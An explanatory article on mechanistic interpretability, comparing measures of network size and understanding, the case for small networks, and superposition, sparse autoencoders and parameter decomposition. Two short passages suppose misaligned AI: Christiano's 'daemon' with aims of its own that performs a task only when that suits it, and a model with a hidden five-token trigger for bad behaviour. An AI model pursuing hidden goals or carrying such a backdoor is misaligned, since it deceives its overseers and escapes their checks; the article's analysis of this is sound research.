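# Small neural networks and interpretability: whether smaller models are easier to understand, and what they cost in benchmark performance

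## What "size" and "understanding" mean for a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce that error. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so a network can do a task well without the people who trained it knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's parameters and internal activity, which algorithm it runs. Some researchers argue that trained networks should be as small as their task allows, because smaller networks are easier for people to understand. Testing that claim requires definitions of "small" and "understand", but both words have several meanings, and a network that is smaller or better understood in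 one sense may not be in another.

### Units, weights and layers

The basic element of a neural network is the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. A common choice of function, ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Weights and biases are both parameters, and each weight connects two units.

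*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes one with only ten parameters. It receives two numbers, one after the other, and must give the position of the second-largest, which in this case is the smaller. Two hidden units hold a running state. Two weights carry each incoming number to the hidden units, four carry each hidden unit's previous activation to both hidden units, and four connect the final state to two outputs, one for each position. The position with the higher output is the network's answer. There are no biases, so these weights are the only parameters.

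ARC also gives a hand-built version in which every weight is +1 or −1, and it is small enough to run on paper. The two hidden units have input weights of +1 and −1. Each unit also receives its own previous activation times −1 and the other's times +1. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the first step gives totals of 3 and −3, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0. At the second step, the first unit gets −3 + 0 + 5 = 2, and the second gets 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The first output is the first unit minus the second, and the other output is the reverse, giving 2 and −2. The first output is larger, so the network correctly selects the first position, which holds the smaller number.

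With d hidden units and sequences of n numbers, the same design has d + d² + nd parameters. As d grows, the d² term soon dominates. With 16 hidden units and sequences of ten numbers, the total is 16 + 256 + 160 = 432.

Most current language models are transformers, which arrange the same ingredients differently. The model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of d numbers. This vector, as it passes through the layers, is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

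h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream before the layer, and h″ is the stream after it. Each component only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier components. This lets a researcher examine what a single component adds.

Attn stands for a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions. A head compares a "query" computed at one position with a "key" at each position it can draw on. It turns the match scores into proportions that sum to one, uses them to average the "values" at those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Queries, keys, values and the final output each need a weight matrix, so a head of width k on a stream of width d has 4dk weights.

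An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary units, usually called neurons, that works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies the nonlinear function and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream. If the stream is 1,000 numbers wide, each neuron has 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights.

### Four measures of size

The usual measure of a network's size is its total number of parameters, which is the figure in most models' names. This total includes weights that are exactly zero, which carry nothing between the units they join and could be deleted without changing the output. The nonzero count, which mathematicians write L0, leaves them out. In a dense network almost every weight is nonzero, so the two figures nearly agree. They differ much more in a weight-sparse network, which is trained so that most weights are exactly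 zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train language models in which as few as about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

A third measure is storage in bits. For a dense network, this is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, so rounding the parameters to fewer bits (quantization) reduces it without removing any connections. For a weight-sparse network, storage must include the positions of the nonzero weights as well as their values. Gao and colleagues estimate that the positions take roughly L0 · log N bits, where N is the total number of parameters.

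The number of parameters active on one input matters mainly for mixture-of-experts models. These replace each MLP block with many blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Gao and colleagues classify these models as dense because the experts' weights are nearly all nonzero, even though most of the weights are not used for any given token.

Two hypothetical networks show how far measures of size can diverge. Network A is dense, with 10 million parameters stored at 4 bits each. Network B has 100 million parameters, but only 2 million are nonzero, and each of those takes 16 bits for its value and 27 bits for its position.

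| Measure | Network A | Network B | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 10 million | 100 million | A |
| Nonzero count | 10 million | 2 million | B |
| Storage | 40 million bits | 86 million bits | A |
| Active on one input | 10 million | 2 million | B |

The active figure for B counts only nonzero weights, since the zeros contribute nothing. Encoding the positions more efficiently would cut B's storage to about 46 million bits, which is still more than A's.

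The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts language models from OpenAI. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters and the smaller 20.9 billion, a ratio of 5.6, but they use only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion on a single token, a ratio of 1.4. Someone studying every expert therefore has 5.6 times as many parameters to examine in the larger model, while someone tracing one token has closer to 1.4 times as many. OpenAI stores the expert weights at 4.25 bits each, which reduces the larger model's file to 60.8 GiB, compared with about 218 GiB at 16 bits per parameter.

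"Small" can also refer to the length of the explanation of a network. Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down. It can be measured for the network's stored file or for an explanation of what the network does, and a network with a small file may still need a long explanation.

### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", ranging from any research on the inside of a model to the work of one particular community. The narrowest technical sense, which is the one that matters for comparing networks of different sizes, requires a causal claim that some internal quantity produces a change in the output and does not merely accompany it.

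A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as whether the current token is inside a quotation. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph, with nodes for the parts and edges for the connections, but they disagree on what counts as a node. Some use whole attention heads or MLP blocks. Gao and colleagues use single neurons and single entries of the residual stream, and each edge is one nonzero weight. By this definition, the simplest possible MLP circuit, a neuron that takes input from one entry of the stream and adds to another, has three nodes and two edges.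 Someone who counted whole blocks would call it one node. Raw circuit sizes from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching off part of the network and seeing what changes. They can set an activation to zero or, as Gao and colleagues do, freeze it at its average over many inputs. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. If two heads can each do the same job alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, because removing one leaves the other to do the job.

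Barez and colleagues measure necessity as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. The score can be well below 1 even when ablation destroys the ability altogether, because guessing still gets some answers right. On a two-choice task where the intact model gets 90% right and guessing gets 50%, the score would be 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. For circuits, researchers often take it to mean that the circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behavior being explained. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers tend to focus more on showing that their explanations are understandable than on whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations. Smaller networks could easily make this problem worse, because a simple explanation with few parts is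 easy to believe.

### How researchers measure understanding

One approach is to test how well people can predict what activates a single unit, as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) do for image-recognition networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The participant sees nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images activates it more. The unit's score is the share of correct picks, and guessing gives 0.5. In the easy version, the new images come from the extremes of the unit's range, so a participant can score well without knowing how the unit responds to images in between. The test also doesn't cover what the rest of the network does with the unit's activation.

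OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, from 2023, replaces the participants with GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes three steps. GPT-4 first receives passages of text with a neuron's activations and writes an explanation. It then simulates how a neuron that fits the explanation would activate. Finally, the explanation is scored by how closely the simulated activations match the real ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the same explanation could fit neurons with different effects. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might prompt a capital letter next, or it might keep count of sentences. A short explanation may also fail to cover a polysemantic neuron, and because it describes a correlation, it may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of text.

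In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) test explanations in two ways. The first test is observational, as OpenAI's score is, and checks whether the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that the explanation picks out. The second intervenes on the neuron to check whether it has a causal role in how the model handles the concept the explanation describes.

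Interpretability can also be measured for whole behaviours, rather than single units, by counting the parts of a circuit. Gao and colleagues remove nodes until they have the smallest circuit that still reaches a set level of error on a task, then count its edges. They average these counts over their tasks using the geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very large circuit. They call circuit size "only a proxy", since a circuit can have few parts and still make no sense to a person. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Finding a small circuit for each behaviour therefore need not give a simple explanation of the whole network.

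In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counts ablations instead, switching off attention heads one after another, in an order meant to do the most damage soonest, until a task is 80% damaged. A low count means that the behaviour depends on a few heads. It doesn't show what those heads do, and removing one might break the task because almost everything later depends on it. Heads also differ in size. By the formula above, a head of width 64 on a stream of width 512 has about 131,000 weights, while one of width 128 on a stream of width 4,096 has about 2.1 million, so one ablation in the second network removes sixteen times as many weights.

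The most demanding measure is an estimate of accuracy derived from the weights. Ordinarily one finds a network's accuracy by running it on a sample of inputs. ARC wants a "mechanistic estimate", which reaches the figure by deduction from the network's structure, and asks whether it comes as close as sampling does for the same amount of computation. (ARC also has a stricter test, surprise accounting, which weighs an explanation in bits.)

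Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for a formal proof that a model's accuracy is at least some value. They judge the proof by its length and by how close the guaranteed value is to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that these aims conflict, since checking every possible input gives the exact accuracy but the longest proof, while guaranteeing "at least zero" takes no work. An insight into the mechanism is useful here if it gives a better guarantee with less computation. But a computer can produce and check such a proof without any person following it, and ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

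### Loss, benchmark scores and the frontier

Loss is the error that training reduces. For a language model, it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Pretraining loss is the average of this loss over a large body of text.

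A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a marking scheme, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. Loss and benchmark scores usually improve together, but loss averages over every token, most of them routine, while a benchmark may depend on a narrow skill. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in one score and hardly any in another. Neither measure shows how a model reaches its answers, since it may reach a correct one by a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

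To weigh capability against interpretability, Gao and colleagues plot pretraining loss on one axis and circuit size on the other, with lower values better on both. In an invented example, model P has a loss of 2.0 and circuits averaging 400 edges, Q has 2.4 and 50, and R has 2.5 and 90. Q is better than R on both measures, so there is no reason to choose R. The choice between P and Q depends on whether capability or interpretability matters more. P and Q lie on the capability–interpretability frontier, the set of models for which neither quality can improve without loss of the other. Going from P to Q moves along the frontier, giving up some capability for more interpretability. A new training method that produced a model with a loss of 2.0 and circuits averaging 100 edges would move the frontier itself, and P would no longer be on it.

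## The argument for keeping trained networks small

Brenden Lake, a computational cognitive scientist at New York University, says in Scientific American's *When It Comes to AI Models, Bigger Isn’t Always Better* that he would "rather try to understand a million parameters than a billion parameters." According to the article, cause and effect are easier to determine in a smaller model, though doing so is often still difficult.

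At least four claims can support a preference for small networks, and one can accept some without the others. The work of inspecting a network grows with the number of its parts, and faster with the number of interactions between them. Fewer bits can encode fewer possible functions, so a network that takes fewer bits to store leaves less to explain. A smaller network has less room for memorised exceptions and for behaviour that no test has shown. Small networks also take little effort and computation to retrain, take apart and check.

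### Parts and interactions

Lake's remark is about the number of parts. Suppose a researcher ablates each parameter in turn, and each test takes a millisecond. Testing a million parameters would take about 17 minutes, and testing a billion would take almost 12 days, even if the larger network ran as fast as the smaller one. But parameters also act together, and n parameters form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Testing every pair would take about 16 years for a million parameters and 16 million years for a billion.

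Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a similar point about human memory in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, so a model with few terms lets them see how its variables work together.

Testing parts one at a time doesn't avoid the problem. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay on very small "toy" models in neuroscience, describes a study in which silencing one neuron or one connection at a time did not accurately explain how even a network with a single hidden neuron worked. The researchers proposed silencing combinations instead. ARC's ten-parameter network has 1,024 combinations of parameters to silence, counting the empty one, and a computer can run through them almost instantly, but the 432-parameter version has about 10^130.

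These counts assume that any part may interact with any other, which overstates the work of inspecting a network with separate modules. Suppose a network has 1,000 parts in 100 modules of ten, and parts in different modules affect each other only through the modules' outputs. There are 45 pairs of parts inside each module and 4,950 pairs of modules, which makes 9,450 pairs to check. A network of 200 parts with no such divisions has 19,900. The larger network therefore takes less work to inspect, so the number of parts is a fair guide only when comparing networks that are organised similarly.

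### Possible functions and the length of an explanation

A network with P parameters of b bits each has 2^(Pb) possible settings, so a fixed architecture can compute at most 2^(Pb) different functions. Ten 16-bit parameters allow at most 2^160 functions, or about 1.5 × 10^48. A billion allow at most 2^(16 billion), a number with about 4.8 billion digits. Specifying one of these functions takes at most 160 bits (20 bytes) for the ten-parameter network and 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) for the billion-parameter network.

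In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) makes a related argument, starting from the finding that too much information overwhelms people and defeats the purpose of an explanation. If explanations can't grow much while models do, each explanation must leave out a larger share of the model. For example, a page of 3,000 characters holds 24,000 bits at eight bits per character. That is far more than ten parameters need, but it's about 1/670 of the file for a million 16-bit parameters and 1/670,000 of the file for a billion.

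Sarkar concludes that explainability "may never win the race against complexity", though he thinks this matters less than it seems. Much AI is used for low-stakes work for which people rarely want explanations, and a model can be useful before anyone can explain it. Even a wrong model can be useful, as the theory of epicycles was for predicting the movements of the planets.

The weakness in Sarkar's argument is the assumption that an explanation should contain every bit in the file. He mentions a counterexample himself. The Navier–Stokes equations describe many aspects of fluid flow without describing the particles that make up the fluid. An explanation of a large network could likewise omit nearly all of its parameters and lose little, if their exact values don't affect the behaviour in question. One would have to examine the network to find out whether they do.

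A short description does not make a network readable. The bound limits how many functions a network could compute, but the one that training finds may still be hard to understand. Minifying computer code, for example, strips out spaces and meaningful names, which makes the code shorter but much harder to follow, without changing what it does. Sarkar's own example of three bodies moving under gravity also counts against relying on size, since Newton's equations describe the system fully in a few lines but have no general solution. Small networks also tend to pack several features into each neuron because they have too few neurons.

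### Room for exceptions and hidden behaviour

The same counting puts an upper limit on how much a network can memorise. There are 2^161 ways to assign yes or no to 161 inputs, so a network with ten 16-bit parameters, which can represent at most 2^160 functions, can't memorise every possible list of more than 160 yes-or-no answers. For a billion such parameters, the limit is 16 billion answers, while ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled pictures, has only about 14 million images.

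In *Open question*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asks whether the smallest logic circuit for a task could contain a "daemon", a part with aims of its own that performs the task only because this suits those aims. Suppose the daemon reasons at length about whether to perform the task well and always concludes that it should. Replacing that reasoning with a fixed "yes" would remove the daemon's ability to decide otherwise and make the circuit smaller, so the original can't have been the smallest.

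Christiano's intuition is that minimal circuits don't contain daemons, but he leaves open the possibility that they can. The intuition could fail if a general procedure for learning or searching takes fewer logic gates than the answers it would find. The smallest circuit would then do its own learning, and its small size would not determine the learned part's goal. Ordinary training also doesn't minimize circuit size, since the designer fixes the number of parameters in advance.

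It is easier to see what a size limit removes in the rule-based models that Rudin discusses. Training looks for the model that minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of each rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. A rule that never applies to any training example can't do this, so the best model under this objective contains no such rule. That supports the claim that small models have less room for untested behaviour. But suppose that 50 of the 10,000 patients in the training data have a rare disease. A rule that correctly identifies all of them, whom the model would otherwise get wrong, cuts the error rate by only half a point, and the penalty removes it too.

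Hidden behaviour can also take up very little space. Suppose a language model behaves badly whenever it sees a particular phrase of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, specifying the phrase takes about 83 bits, while a million 16-bit parameters hold 16 million bits. The bad behaviour itself would take some more, but any network large enough to be useful for language would probably have room for it. Keeping a network small is therefore a safeguard only if shrinking it removes unwanted behaviour before useful knowledge, and showing that it does requires experiments.

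### Cheap experiments and their relevance to larger networks

The practical advantages of small networks are harder to dispute. A researcher can retrain one many times from different random starting points to see whether a finding was an accident of one training run. A network with 16 hidden units has 65,536 combinations of units to ablate, few enough to try them all. Other people can repeat the work without a large company's computers. Eva Portelance, a computational linguist at the Mila-Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, told Scientific American that small models let people outside large institutions innovate.

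These advantages are mainly a reason to study small networks, whereas the other claims are reasons to use them. Researchers can examine a small network directly if it is the one in use, but if they are studying it to learn about a large one, they also have to show that their findings carry over.

Neuroscientists have long used small models to study neural circuits. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used models with one to three hidden neurons to show how neural circuits could carry out logical functions. According to an essay in The Transmitter, recent studies have found that networks of one to four neurons can solve many laboratory decision tasks, such as repeatedly choosing between two levers with different rewards. Other researchers have modelled human behaviour in simple tasks with Centaur, a language model of more than 70 billion parameters. By a rough count of connections,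 it is about 1,000 times larger than a fruit fly's nervous system. The essay argues that models as large as Centaur are hard to learn from because nobody knows how they actually work, so researchers cannot check whether a method of analysis gives the right answer.

Toy models are useful for testing methods, and a failure can be more informative than a success. Researchers have little reason to trust a method on a billion-parameter model if it misleads them about a network with one hidden neuron, though a method that works on the tiny network may still fail on the large one. The technique of silencing combinations is at least usable at scale, since its inventors later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

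Findings about mechanisms are harder to transfer to larger networks or animals. The Transmitter article concedes that some phenomena appear only at scale. For example, successive layers of deep vision networks seem to represent edges, then shapes, then objects. A four-neuron network that solves a two-choice task shows one way of solving it, but an animal or a larger network may do it differently.

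The main evidence that mechanisms can carry over from small models to larger ones comes from induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a passage contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, with each word a single token. At the position of "Lovelace", a head in an earlier layer records that the previous token was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, a head in a later layer uses that record to attend to "Lovelace" and raises its probability as the next token. Researchers described this mechanism in two-layer transformers without MLP blocks, and report that they have since found induction heads in every model they have looked at.

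Studying a tiny transformer can reveal how a much larger one works in some respects. But induction heads are famous partly because they recur across models, so they are a poor guide to how often other mechanisms do. A larger model may also have extra mechanisms for cases that the simple mechanism gets wrong, such as when a name is one token at its first appearance and two at its next. Researchers who studied only the small model would not know about these additions.

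### Whether simplicity costs accuracy

The case for small models would be much stronger if they were as accurate as large ones. Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful variables, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. She found that a model with three rules predicted re-arrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs. But COMPAS is not a trained network, and Rudin thinks people could probably understand it if its owner published it.

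In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model to predict loan defaults from 23 variables. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time, and an interpretable two-layer additive model was right 73.8% of the time. Accuracy varied by about two points between test sets. A decision tree with seven endpoints reached about 72%. The organisers of the competition that supplied the data had assumed that no interpretable model could match the black-box models.

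Rudin and colleagues explain such results with the Rashomon set, the set of all models that perform about as well as the best one. Suppose every complicated model has a simple model within distance δ, where distance measures how much their outputs differ. If four non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each ball contains a simple model, so at least four simple models are also accurate. A larger set can hold more of these balls and therefore must contain more simple models.

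Noise in the data tends to enlarge the set of models that perform about as well as the best one. Semenova and colleagues argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that when outcomes are partly random, complicated models fit the noise in the training data and do worse on new cases. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler class of models, and a larger fraction of the models in that class perform nearly as well as the best.

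Other comparisons are less favourable to Rudin. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which complex models were more accurate, but only by a limited margin. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off, but also no inherent advantage in explainability for interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that adding terms to linear models made them more accurate but less transparent. Sarkar doubts that a model can always be designed to be interpretable from the start.

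Rudin herself now limits the claim, accepting in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language processing. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. That explanation works less well for language models, because the start of a sentence rarely determines the next token. Next-token prediction is therefore noisy by her definition, yet large networks are still better at it. More likely, her argument's other condition fails. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and no model that small performs nearly as well as a good language model.

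Some of her examples from vision also show how to make a network more interpretable without making it small. One design adds a final layer that compares parts of a picture with typical parts from the training images, such as a blue jay's head. The network bases its answer on these comparisons, and it is about as accurate as it was without the layer. But an ordinary deep network still computes the representations that the layer compares, and these are as hard to understand as before.

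Even where an equally accurate small model exists, it may not explain the large one. In the credit data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time to see how much each model depended on it. Scrambling an external risk estimate increased the loss of a complicated model made of boosted decision trees by 18%, but increased the loss of the two-layer additive model by only 1%. The additive model depended more on the number of recent credit inquiries. It predicted defaults about as well but used the variables differently, so a bank that wanted decisions it could understand would have to make them with the simple model, not just use it to explain the complicated one.

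## Why a small dense network can be harder to read

Counting neurons is a fair way to compare how readable two networks are only if each neuron represents a similar number of features. Many neurons in a small dense network may be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several features, which a researcher has to separate before explaining the neuron. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. If that is right, removing neurons without making the network's task easier can make the remaining ones harder to understand.

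### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to analyse in detail. Each network receives n numbers, compresses them into a shorter list of m numbers, and tries to recover the originals. Every input number stands for a feature. It is zero with probability S, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

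h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, h the compressed list, x′ the reconstruction and b a bias. Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance I_i:

L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The importance stands for how much a real task would suffer if the network lacked that feature.

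The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. With W = [1, 0], the network stores the first feature and ignores the second. With W = [1, −1], it stores both, in opposite directions. Suppose the bias is zero and the input is (0.8, 0). Then h is 0.8, multiplying by Wᵀ gives 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns these into 0.8 and 0, which matches the input. The network also reproduces (0, 0.5) exactly. But (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and an output of (0.3, 0), because the two features share a dimension and interfere with each other, partly canceling.

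Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present, and let both features have importance 1. Sharing causes errors only when both are present, and its average loss is p²/3. Storing only the first feature has an average loss of p/3 − p²/4, even if the bias fills in the average value of the second, so sharing is better when p is below 4/7. If each feature is present 5% of the time, sharing has about one-nineteenth of the loss. If the second feature has only a tenth of the first one's importance, sharing is better only when p is below 0.16, because representing the second feature sometimes causes errors in the more important first one.

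The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, the input (0.8, 0) would produce 0.8 and −0.8, so the second output would be badly wrong whenever the first feature was present. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result to write the loss of such a linear network, up to scaling, as

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum is the loss from failing to store features, and the second is the loss from interference. Storing one of the two features gives a total of 1 + 0 = 1, while storing both in opposite directions gives 0 + 2 = 2. A linear network never lowers its loss by representing more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU, interference that pushes an absent feature's output below zero adds no loss, as long as only one feature is present.

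Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store two features in one dimension, varying the features' sparsity and the second feature's importance. As these varied, the trained networks switched abruptly between ignoring the second feature, storing both features and storing only the second. With 20 features and five dimensions, the networks stored only the five most important features when all features were always present. As the features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions, and eventually all the features did.

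### Capacity and the cost of removing neurons

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure sharing by the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives, which they call its capacity:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the network doesn't represent has a capacity of 0. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

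For two opposite features of length 1, W_1 · W_1 is 1 and W_1 · W_2 is −1. Each feature therefore has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2, and together they use the whole dimension.

Five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon in the toy network. Each feature has two neighbours 72° away and two features 144° away. The cosines of these angles are about 0.309 and −0.809, and their squares are 0.095 and 0.655. Each capacity is therefore

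1 / (1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 1/2.5 = 2/5

and five times 2/5 is 2, the number of dimensions.

The pentagon has a kind of interference that the opposite pair avoids. With vectors of length 1 and no bias, a feature at full strength also produces 0.31 at each neighbour's output. A negative bias can remove this, and longer vectors can restore the feature's own output. For example, a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45 return a full-strength feature correctly and leave its neighbours at zero. But a feature at half strength is then returned as 0.28, and one below about 0.31 is returned as zero. The pentagon also works poorly when several features occur at once. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one of the five, and about 2% contain two or more.

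If N equally important features share all D dimensions of a layer equally, each has a capacity of D/N. If the layer has to represent 100 such features, cutting it from 50 dimensions to 25 reduces each feature's capacity from 1/2 to 1/4. Features therefore share more when there are fewer neurons, as long as the network keeps all the features.

It might drop some of them instead. Scherlis and colleagues study a network whose neurons square their inputs, which lets them calculate how best to divide the capacity. If v_i is the importance of feature i, the best allocation is

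C_i = [(k − 1)/(k − 3)] · (v_i/λ) − 2/(k − 3)

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The kurtosis k is high when a feature is usually near zero but occasionally large. The value λ works as a price for capacity, and it rises until the total fits the number of dimensions. The table applies this formula to six features of different importance with k = 21, which corresponds to features that are present about 9% of the time.

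| Importance | Capacity with four dimensions | Capacity with two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |

Halving the dimensions forces two features that previously had their own dimensions to share, and eliminates the two least important features. The smaller network does less and is also harder to read where it handles fairly important features. Features that are common enough don't share dimensions. When k is 3 or less, the best network in this model stores the D most important features separately and ignores the rest, so shrinking it would reduce what it can do without causing any sharing.

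Making a network wider doesn't necessarily reduce how much features share dimensions either. In toy networks with far more features than dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned. Each feature would therefore have the same share of a dimension as before, and extra width would give features more room only once the network had learned all the useful ones. Language has a huge number of rare features, such as features for people whose names each make up less than a millionth of all tokens.

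### Calculating with shared neurons

The toy networks described so far only stored features. To find out whether neurons can also do calculations for several features at once, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each input. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would be enough for 20 features. The researchers gave the network 100 features but only 40 neurons. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were common, but every neuron served many when each feature was present only 0.1% of the time.

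In a smaller example, they worked out how the sharing operates. One neuron has an input weight of 2 from feature A and −½ from feature B, and output weights of ½ to A and 2 to B. If A is 1 and B is absent, the neuron's activation is 2. It adds the correct value of 1 to A's output, but it also adds 4 to B's, which should be zero. A second neuron then pushes B's output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. If B is −1 and A is absent, the first neuron's activation is ½, which adds 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's.

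Someone who examined only the second neuron would find a connection between A and B that isn't in the task. The neuron corrects an error that sharing causes. A network with a pair of dedicated neurons for each feature would have more neurons to examine but no such correction to explain.

Many neurons in the larger experiment had one main feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Their strongest activations would come almost entirely from the main feature, and their weaker ones from a mix of features. A person could therefore do well on the easy version of Zimmermann and colleagues' test by recognising only the main feature.

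### Recovering the larger network

Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of a dense network as a noisy, compressed version of a much larger one, in which each feature has its own neuron and few neurons are active at once. The larger network would have more parts but would be easier to read. One could try to train such a network directly, for example by penalizing activations or using sparse weights. The activation penalty removed superposition from the toy networks but increased their loss. One could instead leave the dense network as it is and work out afterwards what the larger one would look like.

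Sparse autoencoders do this for activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns a list of activations into a longer list in which most entries are zero, then reconstructs the original activations from it. Its training typically minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

where a is the list of activations, â the reconstruction and z the longer list. The second term discourages the use of many entries at once. Each entry has its own direction in the space of activations, so for the pentagon network, a successful autoencoder would turn the two hidden values back into five features.

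These methods have found many features that people can interpret, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems. The reconstruction can miss a significant part of the activations. The features found depend on choices such as the length of the list, so they don't seem to be the network's basic units. Reducing the number of active entries may also stop improving interpretability at some point. One symptom is feature splitting, in which what looks like one feature breaks up into several narrower ones. A list of features also doesn't show which weights create or use them.

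### Splitting the parameters into mechanisms

Braun and colleagues divide up the parameters instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's parameters as one long vector and looks for component vectors of the same length. The components should add up to the original parameters (faithfulness), as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input (minimality), and each should involve as little computation as possible (simplicity).

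Training uses a separate loss for each aim. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original parameters and the sum of the components. For minimality, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input, then runs the network with only the components that contribute most and penalises any change in the output. The simplicity loss favours components whose weight matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind because its output depends on only one direction in the input and always lies along one direction.

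In the pentagon network, the matrix W has two rows and five columns, one column for each feature. A good answer splits W into five matrices that each keep one column and set the others to zero. These matrices add up to W, each has rank one, and a single one is nearly enough when one feature is present. Standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition could find at most two components. APD found all five, with almost exactly the right directions, though they were about 11% too short.

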